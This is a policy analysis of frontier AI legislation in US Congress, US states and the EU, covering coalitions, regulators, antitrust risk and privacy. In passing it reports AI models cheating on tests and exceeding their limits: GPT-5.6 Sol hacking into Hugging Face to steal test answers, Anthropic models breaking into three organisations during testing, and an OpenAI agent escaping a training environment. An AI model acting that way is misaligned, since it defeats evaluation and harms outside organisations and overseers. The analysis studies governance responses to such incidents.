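Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) for placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The requirement is also close to what Altman recommended to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023.

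The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The regulator, CAISI, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only bill compared here that deals directly with AI systems that help build their successors.

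The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those delayed measures would begin in January 2029, the month President Trump's term ends.

None of the three contains children's safety, copyright or antitrust provisions, and none offers to override state law in return for votes. The SAFE AI sponsors call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Other members have proposed smaller frontier bills. One from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a way to shut down AI systems, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI can carry out AI research (Office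 of Congressman George Whitesides).

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

A narrow bill can still have a broad coalition behind it. Stix and Maas (2021) argued for such coalitions in *Bridging the Gap*. They worried about a split between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They suspected that the split was smaller than it looked, and argued that the two groups could cooperate even if it was deep.

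Their model is the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a rule or decision without settling what justifies it. Stix and Maas think this makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters came from very different religious and political traditions. In AI policy, one group might support independent audits to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, and another because it distrusts what companies say about their products, without either having to convince the other.

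Unlike a bundle, an agreement on a single provision that every group supports adds no new opponents to the text and leaves negotiators nothing extra to trade away. But the groups have to find a measure they all want.

Stix and Maas support the idea with three historical cases. They argue that public quarrels in the early 2000s weakened the nanotechnology community's influence, while biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA and helped shape the policy debate. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems stayed united on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. The cases were picked to illustrate a point, and in two of them the participants were mostly experts who already shared a field. They are weaker evidence about an alliance between, say, a parents' group and a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their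 developers.

Stix and Maas also warn that policymakers may treat a divided community as a set of competing interest groups. Leicht's account of the AI Act and SB 1047 suggests the opposite danger, that policymakers will judge a safety measure by its allies. A Republican senator who sees unions and critics of the technology industry behind a testing bill may assume it is part of their wider programme. Allies also expect help in return, and a safety group with ten employees can't work on a children's bill without taking time from its own. These problems can arise even if the allies don't ask to add anything to the safety bill.

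### The coalition letter of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders about the AI framework that senators were negotiating. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The signatories asked for three things as a minimum:

- The government, rather than companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
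- Independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies deploy them, including internally.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states can go further.

About 12 of the organisations work mainly on other subjects. They include Consumer Reports, the children-and-media campaign group Common Sense Media, the government-reform group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Yet the letter mentions extra protections for children who use chatbots only near the end, among measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but are not part of the minimum.

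That is close to what Stix and Maas proposed, except that the signatories also agreed on a reason. Their letter says that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Five years earlier, Stix and Maas had expected that cooperating groups would have to set such claims aside.

The third demand also served the other groups' own aims, because keeping state law intact protects state rules on chatbots and consumer products as well as frontier laws. They also gave up little by signing a letter. A harder test of their support would come if the White House offered them KOSA in exchange for an override of state law, as it discussed with Blackburn in June. Common Sense Media would then have to choose between a children's law it wants and state frontier laws that are not its main concern.

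Most of the letter's signatories are nonpartisan or lean left, as are most sponsors of the bills that followed. By December, all three main proposals met the letter's demand for a floor and required some kind of outside evaluation. Only the SAFE AI draft clearly has the government set the safety standards. The letter probably didn't cause much of this, since the same demands were already common among safety groups and Trahan was under pressure from several directions.

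### How much of the success comes from being narrow

All three enacted laws are narrow, but a narrow subject isn't enough to get a bill enacted. SB 1047, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and Britain's original testing bill were also narrow, and none became law.

Weaker duties explain much of why Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The two bills had the same sponsor and dealt with the same subject, but SB 53 had no audits, no ban on dangerous releases and much smaller penalties. The working group's report also gave Newsom political cover, so weaker duties weren't the only difference, but neither difference involved bundling. New York followed a similar course. The legislature's bill would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Hochul's agreement with legislators replaced most of the bill with California's approach.

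Illinois points to a second explanation. California and New York legislators cut audit requirements in 2025, but Illinois legislators approved them almost unanimously in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos between those decisions. California's law had also shown that companies could operate under a requirement to publish safety frameworks, an example of the spillover Kingdon described. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that risks that had been hypothetical when California acted were documented a year later, such as models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

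Companies and conservatives have shifted their positions too. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it thought such rules should be federal, and has since endorsed a federal measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The July FRONTIER Act would also have freed developers from state frontier laws, which gave OpenAI another reason to support it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank usually wary of regulation, concluded in October that mandatory transparency was the right starting point (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

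The third explanation is party control. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states when these laws passed. The sponsors didn't need to add a children's bill or an override to win Republican votes, so they could keep the text narrow. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois show that Republicans will support a narrow frontier law, but Democrats didn't need their votes to pass it.

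The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a test of whether narrowness itself helps a bill. Its frontier duties were similar to those in the June draft, and Congress faced much the same dangers and politics seven weeks later. The sponsors never introduced the larger draft, but they did introduce the smaller bill, and by Saxena's account a bill like it left committee within two months. Being narrow probably helped, mainly by removing subjects that other committees and interest groups would have fought over. The bill still did not get a floor vote, and the sponsors could not remove the remaining dispute, which was about state law, by cutting other titles.

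A narrow bill that leaves state laws alone offers little to Republicans who want to override those laws. Yet it will need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the new Senate, and more if any Democrats defect. It will also need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Such votes may come from Republicans who share Maloy's view. She praised the SAFE AI outline for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards, after the White House had pressed Utah Republicans not to legislate on AI. Senators whose states want to keep that power could support a federal floor without a side deal.

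The committees may widen the bills anyway. In October Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that covers both catastrophic risks and other AI harms (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). If she becomes chair in January, her committee could add several other subjects to a House bill that contains only frontier rules.

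## Putting different risks under one law and one set of regulators: the EU AI Act

The European Union, unlike the three American states, put its frontier duties into a much broader law, the AI Act of 2024. The act also bans social scoring, regulates software for hiring and border control, and requires labels on deepfakes. Companies have had to follow the frontier duties since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them by demanding information, testing models, fining companies and ordering models off the market.

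### From product safety to general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law, like the EU's rules for toys and lifts. Under such a law, a manufacturer checks that a product meets requirements before selling it, and national inspectors can later remove it from the market. The Commission sorted AI systems by their intended use. It proposed banning a few uses, placing strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and placing almost none on most others. The draft set no duties for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

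*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how the European Parliament then added protections for fundamental rights, against pressure from the Commission. Under the final text, for example, public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them.

ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still under negotiation, and Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies behind such models. France, Germany and Italy preferred to let companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. In December 2023, after three days of talks, governments accepted binding duties for general-purpose models, and Parliament gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition by police. The two sides thus traded concessions on largely unrelated subjects within a single bill. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes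 to 46 in March 2024.

### The duties for models with systemic risk

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act therefore covers copyright in the same chapter as frontier safety.

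Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Chun and colleagues report that this was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with Parliament and the Commission on opposing sides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The company must then do four things:

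- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Officials could focus mostly on the last two and still be applying the Act as written. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

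A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the Act, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach, while Meta signed none of it. Because the chapters were separate, a company that objected to the copyright rules could still commit itself on safety, though the law's copyright duties still apply to xAI.

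### Who enforces which part

| Regulator | What it supervises | Frontier duties? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the Commission | General-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines | Yes |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems, including those in products | No |
| National data-protection authorities, or a similar body | High-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts | No |
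| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI that the EU's own institutions use | No |

The national part of this system is behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report (高, 2026). The deadline was August 2025. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that governments were struggling to coordinate authorities with different structures and too little capacity.

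These delays do little direct harm to frontier safety, because the AI Office alone supervises frontier models. But national authorities remain responsible for AI that runs critical infrastructure, even when a frontier developer builds the system on its own model. If such a system damaged a power grid, the Office would be responsible for the model and a national authority for the system.

The AI Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so the Office is not an independent agency (the definition is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission also enforces competition and platform law, promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with Washington. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that American tariff threats over fines under the Digital Markets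 Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, now hang over the AI Act too. An official who wants to penalise an American developer for poor security may therefore have to consider the risk of retaliation in a dispute that began over antitrust, which the AI Act does not cover.

### Staff and priorities

In May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Two years later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of Parliament that the Office had reached that size and had more than 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit at 36. By either count, more than two-thirds of the Office's staff work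 on other things, such as robotics, innovation or the Act's other rules.

Five members of Parliament from different parties warned in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety and compliance units together have 71 people and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Even if every new post went to frontier models, the total would be well short of 160.

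Handling different risks in one office can also shift priorities. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a chatbot, the Office must say within four months whether it will, but the Act sets no such deadline for evaluating a frontier model. If 80 requests arrived in a year and each took two people four months, they would require 640 person-months. The 35 or so people in the compliance unit can supply 420, and covering the rest would take half of the safety unit's year. The Office could avoid this by refusing requests, since the deadline applies only to its answer, or by keeping the units' staff strictly separate, but the Act doesn't require either.

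So far the Office has not neglected frontier safety. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, and asked additional questions of companies whose models have systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The hacking incidents that summer probably helped make safety a priority, so a quieter year would be a better test of whether the Office neglects it.

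The Office has had more trouble getting access to models. Stan reports that it got access to Anthropic's Mythos only in June, two months after the company announced the model. At that time the Office could ask for access but could not fine a company for refusing.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a pair of bills to simplify EU technology law. One amended the AI Act, and the other amended the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, along with rules on cybersecurity and data sharing.

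The Commission announced the AI bill and the privacy bill together, but legislators handled them separately. The AI bill had to pass before 2 August 2026 to delay the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start that day. It became law in under eight months, while the privacy bill was still in the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). If the Commission had put both into one text, as Canada did with its privacy and AI acts, the AI changes would probably have missed the deadline.

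Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a central disagreement was over AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, lifts and toys. Frontier models were not the main dispute. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

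| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Duties start August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties start August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Hidden marks in AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
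| Frontier duties and fines | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No change |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only one paragraph in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a binding legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Companies can still rely on a code the Commission finds adequate.

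The law's stated reasons for delay also did not apply to the frontier chapter. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The frontier duties don't depend on those standards or national authorities, since they have their own code of practice and the Commission enforces them directly. They had also been in force for almost a year, so a delay would have suspended duties that companies were already following.

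The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers and more work. The Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when it investigates a chatbot or other system that the company built on its own model. The Act's chapter on models includes no equivalent power of entry. But the Act seems to let the Office use what it finds for any purpose under the Act, so an inspection of ChatGPT could also reveal how well OpenAI protects the underlying model. Agence Europe reported that member governments added some limits, such as letting companies decline a "simple request" for information about such systems. The law also requires the Office to have adequate resources, but it leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

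### Models that escape before they reach the market

The frontier chapter has the same scope as the rest of the Act. Product-safety law normally applies once a product goes on sale, and the Act likewise exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the EU market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked into Hugging Face during a test to steal the answers. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that European officials had learned of the OpenAI incident "from a corporate blog". By October the EU was investigating both companies, and it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from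 testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The Commission has a reasonable case, because Sol seems to have been on the market already and a test that reaches another company's live servers looks a lot like real-world conditions. The exemption would be a stronger defence for a model that its developer had never released. Another weak point is the definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A break-in at another company might meet none of these conditions.

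A law written only for frontier models could have made the duties start with training, as SB 1047 would have done in California. The later start may be the most serious drawback of using a product-safety law, because it affects the kind of event that most worries safety researchers.

### Whether a separate frontier law would have passed

Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so four governments representing more than 35% can block a bill. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47%, so in late 2023 they would have needed only one more government to block a separate bill on general-purpose models. To block the same rules inside the AI Act, they would have had to give up the rest of a law that most governments wanted, including the exceptions for police.

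Timing also favoured the package. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and the June 2024 elections were approaching. If the new Commission had proposed a frontier act when it took office in December 2024, and that act had taken as long as the AI Act, 39 months from proposal to entry into force, it would have become law in March 2028. A short bill could have moved faster, but by then the mood in Brussels had turned against new rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Governments and industry had objected to that proposal for separate reasons, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a separate AI bill could easily fail in that period.

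Bundling exposed the frontier duties to attacks on the whole Act. The companies that asked for a pause in 2025 wanted it to cover those duties, and whenever the Commission reopens the Act, a government can propose changes to the frontier chapter too. In 2026, however, the Omnibus took little away from frontier safety, and the chapter might not exist if it had not been part of a larger package.

If the frontier duties had depended on the same technical standards and national authorities as the high-risk rules, Parliament and the governments would probably have postponed them too. The Commission would then have had no power to fine OpenAI or Anthropic for any breach of those duties after the summer's hacks. Drafters who put a frontier measure in a broad law can reduce the risk of such a delay by giving the measure a separate chapter with its own enforcer and start date.

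### Dedicated offices and consumer-protection agencies

Legislators could instead assign AI safety to an office that does nothing else. New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services comes close, as would the Commerce Department regulator proposed in the American bills. Its staff would not also have to handle deepfake complaints. But a small office that deals with a handful of companies may come to depend on them for information and future jobs, and a hostile government can easily cut it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can draw on the Commission's lawyers and on colleagues with years of experience enforcing competition and platform law.

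A consumer-protection agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission already has investigators and courtroom experience, and it could punish a developer for breaking a published safety promise, since that may deceive customers. But it generally cannot make a company test a model or hold back a release, and it usually acts after someone complains. Also, most victims of an engineered pandemic or a failed power grid would not be customers of the AI company.

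Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, make the best case for relying on existing agencies. They argue that a general-purpose model has so many uses that rules aimed at the model itself end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses instead, and they consider computing power a poor proxy for most harms. Their argument is persuasive for biased hiring software or bad legal advice, where the harm depends on how someone uses the model. It is weaker for the theft of a model's weights, or for a model that breaks out of a test, because the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use.

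## Where the agendas conflict: antitrust, privacy and safety duties

Competition law requires rival companies to make decisions independently, but some proposals for reducing catastrophic risk depend on rivals deciding together. The European Commission enforces both competition law and the AI Act, so its officials could have to judge the same safety agreement under two laws with opposite aims. Privacy law can also conflict with safety rules, because catching a dangerous user may depend on records that a privacy law requires the company to delete. Legislators who bundle these subjects have to choose between the aims or find wording that serves both.

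### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by justifying them, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A company that acts alone does not break section 1, even if it copies its rivals. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

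Safety is not a dependable defence in antitrust cases. An engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation.

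The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of its main treaty. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) assessed 14 ways AI developers might cooperate, some possible now and some suited to much more advanced AI, and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. European companies also have nobody to ask for permission. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies can still argue that an agreement benefits consumers enough to be lawful, but they must judge that themselves and may be fined if they are wrong.

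### Incident reports and safety standards

Sharing incident reports carries little legal risk if companies choose the contents carefully. Antitrust officials worry when rivals exchange information that helps them coordinate prices or output. In a case about rental software, the Justice Department objected that landlords were sharing non-public data on the rents their tenants paid, according to the American Action Forum. A report that a model escaped from a test by exploiting a particular software flaw doesn't contain that kind of information, but it would be riskier if it also included the model's release date or unpublished test scores.

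The 2015 cyber law exempts companies that share cyber threat information from antitrust liability, but that exemption suits reports of hacking attempts better than reports of models deceiving their testers. Legislators can avoid most of the antitrust problem by having companies report to a government office, as the state frontier laws do. The office can pass on the technical lessons without the commercial details. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for common protocols for reporting incidents, which would make the reports easier to compare.

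Agreements on safety standards are usually lawful, but companies have used standards to exclude rivals. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new voting members to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court later upheld a judgment against one of the makers. An AI standard requiring developers to be able to withdraw any model they release would exclude everyone who publishes model weights, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Such a rule has a serious safety argument behind it, but it would also benefit companies that keep their weights private.

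Rivals can also use a standard to limit how hard they compete on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly agree on a test so easy that none of their models would fail it.

It is harder to tell whether antitrust law discourages AI companies from testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, but only with models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cited these tests in a comment to federal regulators, along with an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries might be keeping unreleased models out of such tests. But the companies may instead have wanted to protect their secrets, so the example is weak evidence about the law's effect. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said that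 clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how" labs can collaborate on safety standards.

A 1993 statute on joint research already gives companies some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to research ventures it covers, and companies that notify the government of a venture are liable only for actual damages. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, cited the statute in its comment to the regulators. But the statute generally does not protect an agreement that limits the members' other research, so it would be little help to companies that agreed to slow down.

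### Agreeing to slow development

A coordinated slowdown is the hardest kind of joint action to defend, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are then notified and pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. Felstead ranks several versions of the scheme by legal risk.

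| Design | How it works | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, possibly illegal per se |
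| Statute | The law orders developers to stop at a set threshold | Very low, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is legally safe but may achieve little, because less careful companies can catch up. Promises, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal's legal risk depends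 on those details. If each lab announced its own limit, there would be little to sue over, but a signed agreement with inspections would resemble the formal version in the table.

Constantin reported that OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a training environment in September, a pause the company says came "at a real competitive cost". A company can lawfully make such a decision alone, but the competitive disadvantage is why OpenAI wants its rivals to accept the same limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also makes the case for antitrust, on the grounds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

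On 18 September four consumers filed a class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety talks between rivals would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

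The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case because companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. But the plaintiffs do not need to show that the safety concerns were fake, and the possible damages are large. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months because their chatbot improved more slowly, their losses would be $300 million. A court would triple that to $900 million, and any one defendant could have to pay all of it.

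### Exemptions, official supervision and advance review

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, which would protect companies from both private and federal lawsuits. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation. Putting it there would have settled a conflict between safety and antitrust with very little public debate.

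A government-run process gives officials more control. The Defense Production Act already offers companies a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take under a government-approved voluntary agreement. A federal official chairs the meetings, antitrust officials monitor them, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress could also set the limits itself, which Felstead calls the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

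Under advance review, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This needs no new law, but the department's answer does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over a waiver. That seems right for incident reports and testing, but much less so for a binding slowdown.

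The objection to all these protections is that executives who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, customers and release dates. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead. Felstead also rejects a general exemption, partly because the AI industry is already concentrated. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad one. Legislators could reduce the risk of collusion by limiting an exemption to named safety topics, requiring an official to attend and keep records, and setting an expiry date.

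This puts some supporters of a broad package in an awkward position. Amy Klobuchar, the lead sponsor of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, was also negotiating the Senate's September draft on unsafe models. If that draft included a waiver, she would have to help protect some of the companies her antitrust bill would restrain.

### Compliance costs and the number of competitors

Safety duties can reduce competition even when companies never speak to each other. Testing, auditing and legal advice cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take a larger share of the small company's revenue. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue from a developer earning $100 million and 0.1% from one earning $10 billion.

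| Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost if duties start above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $450 million | 2.2% | Nothing |
| $550 million | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The revenue threshold protects the smallest company, which might otherwise leave the market. But a company that grows just past $500 million suddenly takes on a $10 million cost, and at a 10% profit margin it would need another $100 million in sales to recover it. Legislators can smooth this jump by phasing the duties in, or by having the government run the tests and charge developers in proportion to revenue. At 0.1%, the company with $550 million in revenue would pay $550,000.

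A compute threshold depends on the model rather than the company's sales, so it can cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. But it misses developers who reach the same capability with less computing power. Most of California's duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would escape them.

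Compliance costs are a stronger objection to broad AI laws than to frontier laws. For a ten-person company selling hiring software, an audit could cost a large part of a year's income. For a developer that spends $1 billion on training, $10 million in compliance costs would equal 1% of that budget. Combining rules on hiring software with frontier duties can make the whole package look like a threat to small companies, even if the frontier duties apply only to a few large ones.

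Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics have accused the large AI companies of this since Altman recommended licensing in 2023. In September 2026 Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has made the same accusation with the phrase "moat-digging," although it has also fought state AI laws.

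The record on safety rules only partly supports the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have restricted it much more than the laws that followed. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have had reason to support that bill. But capture can also produce weak rules, and OpenAI stood to benefit from a federal bill that would have freed it from stricter state laws.

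Looking at whom each provision burdens is more useful than guessing at motives. A testing duty that applies only to the largest developers costs them money, while an antitrust exemption benefits them. A company that sincerely wants a shared limit should be willing to accept one written into law, without an antitrust exemption for private agreements.

The agendas conflict more deeply over how many frontier companies there should be. Antitrust campaigners want more of them, but safety limits are harder to maintain among many companies. If each of four developers had an independent 5% chance of breaking a limit in a given year, the chance that all four kept it would be 81%. With ten developers, it would fall to 60%. Having fewer companies would leave more power with each of them, which worries many safety advocates as well. Changing a law's wording cannot remove this tradeoff between safety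 and competition.

### Privacy rules and the monitoring of users

Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data a company needs for a stated purpose and deleting it when that purpose ends. The EU's GDPR requires it, and so would the American privacy bills of 2022 and 2024. Safety teams often want to keep more data, because someone seeking help with a weapon can split the work into harmless-looking questions spread over several accounts and weeks. A company that deletes conversations every day may never see the pattern.

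Monitoring also exposes many innocent people's conversations. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are trying to build a weapon, and an automated filter flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. Reviewers would then read the conversations of 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 innocent ones. A better filter would flag fewer innocent users, but it would still flag some.

Storing conversations for longer also increases what a thief, a court or a careless employee could reveal. In 2025 a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy. ITIF points to a March 2023 bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

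Privacy law leaves room for safety monitoring. The GDPR lets companies process data when the law requires it, and the 2022 American privacy bill allowed data use for security and legal obligations. A frontier AI law can therefore authorise monitoring if it states the purpose of the monitoring, sets a deletion date and bars the company from using the records for advertising or training. If Congress wrote the privacy and safety laws separately and didn't explain how they fit together, companies would have to guess, and cautious ones might delete records that investigators later needed. This risk is one of the better arguments for drafting the two sets of rules together.

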